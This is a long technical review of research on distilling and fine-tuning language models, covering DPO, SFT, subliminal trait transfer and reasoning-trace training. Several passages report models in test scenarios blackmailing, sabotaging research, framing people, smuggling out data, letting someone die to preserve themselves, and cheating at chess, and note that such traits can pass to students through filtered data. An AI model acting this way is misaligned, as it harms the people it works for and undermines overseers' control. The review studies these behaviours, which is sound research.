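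Their mathematical argument is more compatible with the student gaining new ability. It concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that puts each input into one of two classes. Suppose the student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Both teachers make errors, but the difference between them still points, on average, toward the truth. In many dimensions the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's, so the student usually becomes a better classifier, even if it was already more accurate than both teachers. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. However, the theorem can't distinguish new ability from better use of an old one, because a classifier can't be given a better prompt or a second attempt that might reveal a hidden ability.

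Elicitation is the more likely explanation for most of the gain on GSM8K, given who wrote the answers. Comparing pass@k before and after training would test this better.

### Why SFT usually comes first

If preference tuning mostly draws out existing behaviour, it should work poorly when the student rarely shows that behaviour. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found this in mathematics. Its more than 1,000 training runs divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference pairs. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture that favoured preference pairs usually won. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

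Skipping SFT entirely worked badly. The base model often answered word problems in a word or a phrase, even when the prompt asked for steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it reasoned in steps somewhat more often, but it did not learn the required format, and its accuracy barely improved. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results on GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The researchers checked 50 answers by hand and found that the SFT had gotten the model to use the required format. The benefit was more gradual for instruction following, where the base model's style was less of an obstacle.

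Their explanation is that DPO penalises a student for moving far from the reference model. Step-by-step working is far from what the base model does, so SFT has to move the reference model first. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ helped slightly. In a summary of this work, Raghavendra says that SFT supplies the style of reasoning, and preference tuning can then use its weaker signal to make the reasoning more accurate. The claim about style is well supported, but the claim about accuracy has less support, because in mathematics even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

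### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a more detailed account of how DPO changes a student's probabilities. During DPO, the rejected answer becomes less likely, as intended, but the chosen answer often does too, along with rephrasings of both. The loss permits this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Since probabilities must sum to one, other outputs must become more likely.

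In one example, the student gives token A a probability of 80%, token B 15% and token C 5% at a position where the rejected answer contains C. Training lowers C's raw score and raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their probabilities. After a gradient step of size 1, the probabilities are about 90% for A, 9% for B and 1% for C. B lost about 6 percentage points and C about 4, although the training pair contained no evidence against B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when another model wrote the answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect reinforces itself, because training makes the rejected answer ever less likely.

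Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position of the chosen answer, they recorded the token the student ranked first. Over eight passes of DPO, the total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63, while every other kind of answer they tracked became less likely. For comparison, SFT raised the chosen answer's log-probability from −130 to −90.

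Squeezing fits the results on mathematics. In a base model that usually gives a bare answer, it would strengthen the bare answer, whereas after some SFT it would strengthen the worked solution. It also fits elicitation, since a student that settles on its most probable answer will score higher in one attempt if that answer tends to be right. If that answer is wrong, the student will give it more often. But squeezing can't explain why a student goes from six bold headings to 81, which is far from its old habits, so the difference between the two answers must also affect what it learns.

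Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by first running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to an ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model. These comparisons again measured only the judges' preferences, not accuracy.

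Making rejected answers less likely may also help the student, and could be one reason why DPO generalises better than SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated this part of DPO from the part that makes preferred answers more likely. It had no clear effect of its own on the student's final behaviour on prompts like those in training, but later in training it did affect behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

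## Training on examples of good conduct: phrasing, identity and deeper traits

Developers also use SFT to shape a student's behavior, training it on answers in which an assistant is honest, considerate or unwilling to do harm. This may change how the student acts or only how it writes. Lin and colleagues found disclaimers and apologies among the tokens that tuning shifts, which is consistent with a change in writing alone. Later experiments found changes in both writing and behavior.

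### Taking on the teacher's name

In a 2026 experiment, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday prompts from several teachers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They dropped examples that mentioned AI or named a model or its developer. They used LoRA to train each student on a single teacher's answers, with human answers as a control. They then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

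The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of its replies after training on the human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. It called itself GPT in 45.5% of replies after training on the human answers and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect on what it called itself. Results varied among ten students that had already been instruction-tuned, and some hardly changed.

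This probably happens because recent pretraining text contains a lot of chatbot output, and base models learn from it which name goes with which writing style. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger in those with more recent pretraining data. Students also tended to name an older, better-known model from their teacher's family. For example, one Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

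To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have many cities"). This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of claiming to be Claude still rose by 28 points, compared with 66 for the original answers, so it must have picked up something besides style.

After training on Sonnet 4's answers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers, but it did not adopt Sonnet 4's positions on China. When the researchers asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each, it asserted the Chinese government's position far more often than Sonnet 4, which almost never did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested".

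This is good evidence that a student can adopt a teacher's name without its views, but it comes from a single training run. In most replies, the student did not call itself Claude. Qwen's own post-training may also have fixed its answers on these subjects too firmly for 1,000 unrelated examples to change them.

A change of style can still affect conduct. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning a model on a particular style makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests written in that style.

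### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell the teacher in a system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

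Lists of numbers have no tone or phrasing that a student could associate with cat lovers. Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having started from the same parameters. In a simplified version of the argument, acquiring the trait has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, while the student still has the original ones. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

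$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the two models started from different parameters, $\Delta$ does not have this meaning for the student. The argument applies more directly to a teacher whose parameters have changed than to one that only has a system prompt.

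Consistent with this account, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement more closely with small Pythia models fine-tuned to favour an animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and the order of pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect of number lists is usually tiny.

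Sharing a starting point with the teacher no longer gave students a consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These include probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. When students are instead trained only on the sampled text, a few tokens seem to matter most. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) identifies rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

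Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile. A Qwen2.5-7B student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with LoRA, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. That description is too strong, because Tang and colleagues obtained the transfer with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters, but the effect clearly depends on training settings.

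A prompt can also produce a simple trait such as fondness for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass in the same way. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer general instructions, and removed everything related to counting letters or spelling. A student from the same model trained on 11,000 of these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best system prompt they tried reached only 29.8%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers did not improve.

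The Qwen student could already count letters a little, so part of its gain may be elicitation. Elicitation does not explain its results on another task, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, because no pretraining text could have contained those outputs. The student accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula and 92% for the teacher. But to do this it needed the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. It learned only the format of the answers when it was trained on sampled text alone.

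Students also picked up conduct from lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game, then trained students on number lists the teacher generated, again using the teacher's token probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Training on numbers from an unaltered teacher did not increase cheating.

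### Why filtering the answers often fails

Research on subliminal learning and on ordinary training data suggests that deleting the teacher's answers that show an unwanted trait may not be enough to keep the student from learning it. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind traced three traits of the model Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

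The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when trained on the answers originally used for Olmo 3, or on new ones from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The choice of teacher had little effect on the student's distress.

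They then looked for the answers responsible. The prompts that mattered most for doubts about the date were the 734 where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Replacing an answer shows the student another way to behave in that situation, whereas deleting it leaves no example, so the student generalises from the remaining Gemini answers. The researchers do not know whether those answers convey a general persona or contain mild forms of the trait that a filter misses. They doubt that subliminal learning is the cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. Transfer between different models was weak in Tang and colleagues' number experiments,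 so this argument is still reasonable, though no longer conclusive.

### Examples with and without reasons

Stating the principle behind incomplete examples may help a student generalise from them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in simulated scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a similar opportunity for misconduct and did not take it. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

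The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction from the transcripts before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new ones. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

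A dataset that looked much less like the test did equally well with 3 million tokens, while the simulated temptations used about 85 million. In each example, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the trained model's rate of misconduct was 19%.

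These tests measured what the model did in the scenarios, so the improvement went beyond wording. It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can improve the advice as well as the explanation, and Kutasov and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy tried to isolate the effect of stating reasons in the training answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer, it boxed 94.5%. With that sentence still in place, it boxed 97.4% even when the boxed answers in the training data did not count toward the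 loss.

That sentence states a rule but gives no reason for it, and the student may have learned to write the rule and then act consistently with it. A neutral opening, which only described the question as part of a larger set of problems, also raised the figure to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, so the content mattered, but much of the gain did not depend on it.

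Their animal-welfare experiment used real reasons in the training answers. One set advised moving a harmless spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer, and another gave the same advice because moving the spider makes less mess. On new prompts, students trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than students trained on the practical ones. This is a weak test of conduct because the judge scored expressed concern, and only one group had been trained to express it.

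### How far a trained behaviour reaches

Shared starting parameters matter most when the training text has no visible connection to the trait. A student from a different model family than its teacher can still learn conduct from text that explains it. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus approached many subjects through a philosophy of impermanence. In simulated scenarios, the model chose to let someone die or to smuggle out data at least 40% of the time before this training and less than 3% of the time after it.

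Much of the contrast with the questions about China probably comes from the content of the training answers. Claude's everyday answers demonstrated its writing style but contained little that would change the student's position on Taiwan. The answers about impermanence expressed a view of loss and endings that bears directly on whether a model should do harm to preserve itself.

The apparent depth of a change also depends on how closely the test resembles the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on simulated temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A small change of context can also hide a trait. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time was trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt. When Nief and colleagues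 left that prompt out of the test, the student named wolves 12.9% of the time.

Later training can undo much of a change, even one that holds up on a test unlike the training data. De la Fuente and Conmy took a released Qwen3-32B model trained on impermanence answers and trained it further on its own answers to ordinary instructions. At the worst point, it lost 88% of its improvement in the simulated scenarios. Researchers at Anthropic had also released a version first trained on documents explaining the intended principles and the reasons for them, a method they call model spec midtraining. That version lost 39%, although each figure comes from a single run.

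## Training on worked solutions: when capability does rise

Models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT learned mostly from finished answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 instead provide long traces in which the model tries an approach, checks it and backs up when it fails. Students trained on these traces solve many more problems than they did before training. This is the strongest evidence against the view that a teacher's text changes only a student's style.

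### DeepSeek's six students

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept the correct, readable ones. The training set had 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest of the 2023 copies had received. About 627,000 of the examples were reasoning traces, nearly all in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered general tasks such as writing and translation.

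DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on this set using SFT for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy in percent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American competition for strong high school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
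| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored well below it on GPQA, a science benchmark. GPQA requires a lot of factual knowledge, which a model that small can hardly have learned from these traces.

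DeepSeek compared the students with other models rather than with the models they were trained from, so the "before" scores have to come from other sources. The 32B student started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 8.2% of AIME 2024 in the token-swapping experiments of Meng and colleagues. The instruction-tuned version of that model solved 26.7% in another test. Prompts and sampling differed between these tests, but that is very unlikely to explain the student's rise to 72.6%.

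DeepSeek also trained the same 32B base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about 26 points lower than the student trained on R1's traces.

Memorised test problems probably explain little of this. DeepSeek took its mathematical training problems only from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, though it acknowledges that some paraphrased test problems could have remained. R1 itself solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

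### A thousand traces or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large gain from far less text. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They then removed questions that were badly formatted or that either of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 examples from 50 fields, favouring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The researchers accepted that only 53.6% of the traces reached the correct answer because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

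Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from the same model and used 817 problems. They selected these from tens of millions by discarding any that strong models solved too easily. The solutions came from people and several models, including R1. The researchers favoured solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks of the results.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
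|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, as measured for s1 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1: 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Untuned, as measured for LIMO | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO: 817 solutions | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| 114,000 R1 traces, mixed subjects | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| 100,000 short solutions | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |

The last two rows are comparisons that Ye and colleagues ran on the same starting model. Training on 100,000 short solutions made it worse on every test. Training on the 114,000 traces from R1 greatly raised its AIME score but lowered its science score, so training on long traces does not always help. LIMO's gains carried over to unfamiliar material. None of its training problems were in Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese high school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

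The untuned model's AIME score differs by ten points between the two studies, which shows how noisy a 30-problem test is. Muennighoff and colleagues scored one attempt per problem, so each problem was worth 3.3 points. The gains are still much larger than that noise.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. In support, they report that the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which had seen less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining, reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 after training on the same 817 solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from s1 that the capability was latent in the pretrained parameters. This is elicitation as the superficial alignment hypothesis describes it, but the examples bring out mathematical ability, not just style.

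### Why copying the form can raise accuracy

A long trace has its own vocabulary and rhythm, but writing one also lets a language model do more computation before it answers. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to state the answer at once, the whole solution must fit into that computation. When it writes out its working first, each intermediate result becomes input for the tokens that follow, so it can take many more steps in sequence.

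The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to problem $x$ depends on the traces $r$ it might write on the way:

$$P_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_r P_\theta(r\mid x)\,P_\theta(a\mid x,r)$$

Training can raise this probability by changing only the first factor, which is how likely the model is to write each kind of trace. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 90% of the time when it works step by step and 20% of the time when it answers directly. If it works step by step in 5% of its attempts, its accuracy is 23.5%. If training raises that share to 95%, its accuracy becomes 86.5%, even though it is no better at either method.

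The habit of checking has a similar effect. A solution with 20 steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, is entirely right only 36% of the time. If the model rereads its work and fixes half of its mistakes, that rises to 60%.

Muennighoff and colleagues showed the effect of longer reasoning without changing the model's parameters. When the model was about to stop, they blocked the token that ends the reasoning trace and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the insertion it reread the question and counted three. This method, called budget forcing, raised the model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is only two more problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off after about six insertions, and blocking the end of the trace too often sent the model into loops.

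Using the same number of tokens on separate short attempts works much less well than using them on one long attempt. On a set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did but hardly raised GPT-4o's score. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the attempts being independent, so that none can build on or correct another.

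### What students take from a trace

If training on traces improves a model because of their form, corrupting their content should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. They altered the traces in various ways, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

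| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

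(The paper prints 56.7 for the untuned model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Training on wrong answers and false arithmetic lowered the student's score by a few points, while shuffling the steps removed nearly all of the gain. Students trained on traces with shuffled or deleted steps still sounded like reasoning models. After training on shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though it had nothing yet to reconsider. Another student, trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untuned model and wrote nine times as much, but it scored 53.5, slightly less than the untuned model.

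In this experiment, which is close to a direct test, style alone did not raise accuracy. The student improved only when the traces showed how one step follows from another. Vocabulary mattered little, though in other work, removing hedging words did more damage.

Li and colleagues' data support the claim that a student can learn a method from examples full of local errors, as long as the method remains visible. Their broader conclusion, that structure matters and content does not, is too simple. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain many sound steps, and a trace with random digits still shows the plan in words and algebra. Shuffling the steps also spoils content, because a step that refers to an earlier result makes no sense before it. And the student became almost useless when every digit was random.

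The gain depended on long traces. After Li and colleagues trained a student on long traces, it solved 40.0% of AIME problems, up from 16.7%, and wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per problem, up from 825. When they trained the same model on conventional short solutions instead, its AIME score fell to 13.3% and its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on only ten step-by-step solutions written by its instruction-tuned version. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 37.8 to 64.0. The result hardly depended on which ten examples they drew. Ten solutions with wrong answers raised the average to 62.6, ten with garbled text to 51.6 and ten with shuffled steps to 52.4. Ten answers without any working lowered it to 8.3.

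Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from learning to produce a step-by-step format, because ten examples, especially garbled ones, cannot teach a model much mathematics. Their conclusion is convincing for this model, but readable examples raised the average by 26 points and garbled ones by 14, so about half of the gain depended on the examples being readable. Solutions matched to the wrong problems lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 54.2 to 48.4.

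The base model's score is also an unreliable baseline. On one of the tests, which covers college mathematics, it is 21.6 in one of the paper's tables and 37.5 in another. A score that varies this much between evaluations probably depends on how often the model gives an answer the grader can use, as well as on how well it reasons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the expected form of answer, as it did in 2023 when targeted examples raised a student's score on Natural Questions.

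A model that starts working in steps and then solves more problems is using a better procedure, even if it could have used that procedure all along. So the students' reasoning is not necessarily an illusion, although the paper's title suggests it is.

### Whether students can solve new problems

A model's accuracy in one attempt can rise because it has gained a new ability or because it uses an existing one more reliably. To separate the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that reinforcement learning and distillation had different effects.

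Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in single attempts but slightly narrowed the set of problems the model could solve at all. In one long run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of unfamiliar problems solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

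DeepSeek's 7B student did better than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whether the models had few attempts or many. Yue and colleagues infer that the student learned new reasoning patterns from the teacher through distillation. The logic is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes occasionally, whereas a teacher's trace can contain reasoning the model would never have written.

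Lucky guessing is one reason for caution about this inference. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, they read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME problems they could judge for the base model, and to four of six for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Programming tests, where a guess has almost no chance of passing, showed the same pattern for reinforcement learning.

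The prompt is a more serious limitation, because a better one might well have let the base model solve more problems. The researchers gave it no worked examples so as to treat all models alike, although they observed that it often produced unformatted or nonsensical text without them. The number of attempts is also arbitrary, since even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts.

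The two models also do different amounts of work in one attempt. A long trace often contains several attempts at a problem, with a check after each. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on long traces made answers to AIME problems 19 times as long. If the same holds for DeepSeek's student, giving both models 100 attempts allows the student far more computation.

A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that this training elicits ability the student already has. On a set of olympiad problems, a student trained on 17,000 of R1's traces did about as well in one attempt as the untuned model did with 2 to 16 attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best. The untuned model kept improving beyond 128 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the same training. So students improved most where they could already find solutions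 by sampling.

If DeepSeek's student did gain something new, it may have been knowledge rather than a pattern of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes such gains to new knowledge in the teacher's text. Hundreds of thousands of worked solutions contain many theorems and techniques that a 7B model may not have already learned. A student that learns to apply them has become more capable, whether what it learned is called knowledge or reasoning.

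The size of the training set probably matters. Ten examples, or even a thousand, can do little more than change how a model uses what it already knows. Training on 800,000 could both elicit existing knowledge and teach the model something new, and the pass@k result makes some teaching likely. However, that result comes from a single 7B student, and better prompts might bring the base model's results closer to the student's.

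### How developers used distillation in 2026

The students described so far learned from larger or stronger models. By 2026, many developers were also using distillation to combine skills they had first produced with reinforcement learning. Training one model in several fields, one after another, tends to erode what it learned earlier. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 instead trained a separate expert for each field and then had one student learn from all of them through on-policy distillation. NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. In this approach, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and share its base model.

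GLM-5 was distilled from an earlier version of itself to recover abilities that had weakened in later stages of training. Cursor, a programming tool company, used self-distillation for its model Composer 2.5. The model acted as teacher when its prompt included a hint about the desired behaviour, and the student learned to match the teacher without the hint. In these cases most of the new capability came from other training or from extra information, and distillation transferred it to the final model.

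Traces from a stronger outside model are still useful early in training. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert estimates that developers have used around a million prompts with high-quality answers for SFT, and says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Lambert thinks this data helps most when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Developers then do more filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. As they have expanded reinforcement learning, distillation has come to account for a smaller share of the final performance, though this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

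The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the teams behind two open projects, OpenThoughts and OLMo, had trouble improving their training sets by switching to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller teacher often worked better. Yang and colleagues found that a close match between teacher and student mattered more than the teacher's strength. Switching teachers did have some success with s1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the follow-up, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead of Gemini's.

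The teacher's ability also limits which problems its students train on, because developers normally keep only the traces that reach a correct answer. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 solutions from Qwen3-32B for each problem in AIME 2025 and got no correct solution for about 13% of the problems. To recover such problems, they find the point early in a failed attempt where the teacher's uncertainty rises sharply, give it a hint there and let it continue. They then discard solutions that seem to jump to the known answer without deriving it. In their tests, students trained on the enlarged set did better than students trained only on the teacher's unaided solutions.

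### The dispute over Claude and GPT outputs

Because a teacher's text can raise capability, American companies have an interest in who trains on their models' outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledges that it pretrained R1's base model on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

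DeepSeek also tested whether a model can develop long reasoning without training on a reasoning model's traces. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. So a model can develop long reasoning without copying it, though the experiment doesn't establish which text went into R1.

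The claims about Claude are less well documented. Lambert reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using its models in a data pipeline suited to reinforcement learning. Lambert says there were very few samples, and guesses that they were used to start an internal model or run a small experiment. Lambert also asserts, without giving data, that developers have got around the intended limits of commercial services to obtain reasoning traces, and that this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

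What a model calls itself is weak evidence of where its training text came from. In the identity experiments, OLMo-3-32B often called itself GPT even after training on human answers alone. It rarely called itself Claude, so there is more reason to suspect that a model that often does was trained on Claude's text. But its developers may have collected that text from public web pages or datasets without querying Claude.

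People disagree about how much such text contributes. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued in 2026 that distillation was taking place during reinforcement learning and becoming more important to performance. Lambert replied that using the strongest American models as teachers at that stage would cost too much and bring little benefit. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A firm answer would require retraining one of these models without the disputed text, which only its developers could do.

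## Training on another model's answers: reasoning that gets worse and can be restored

Training on a teacher's everyday chat answers can make a student much worse at mathematics, even though training on a teacher's worked solutions can make it much better. The clearest evidence comes from the off-model experiments of May 2026, which also tried pirate talk. The researchers collected several models' replies to prompts from the Alpaca dataset and used LoRA to train each student on one teacher's replies. They tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and MATH-500 and Olympiads (competition mathematics).

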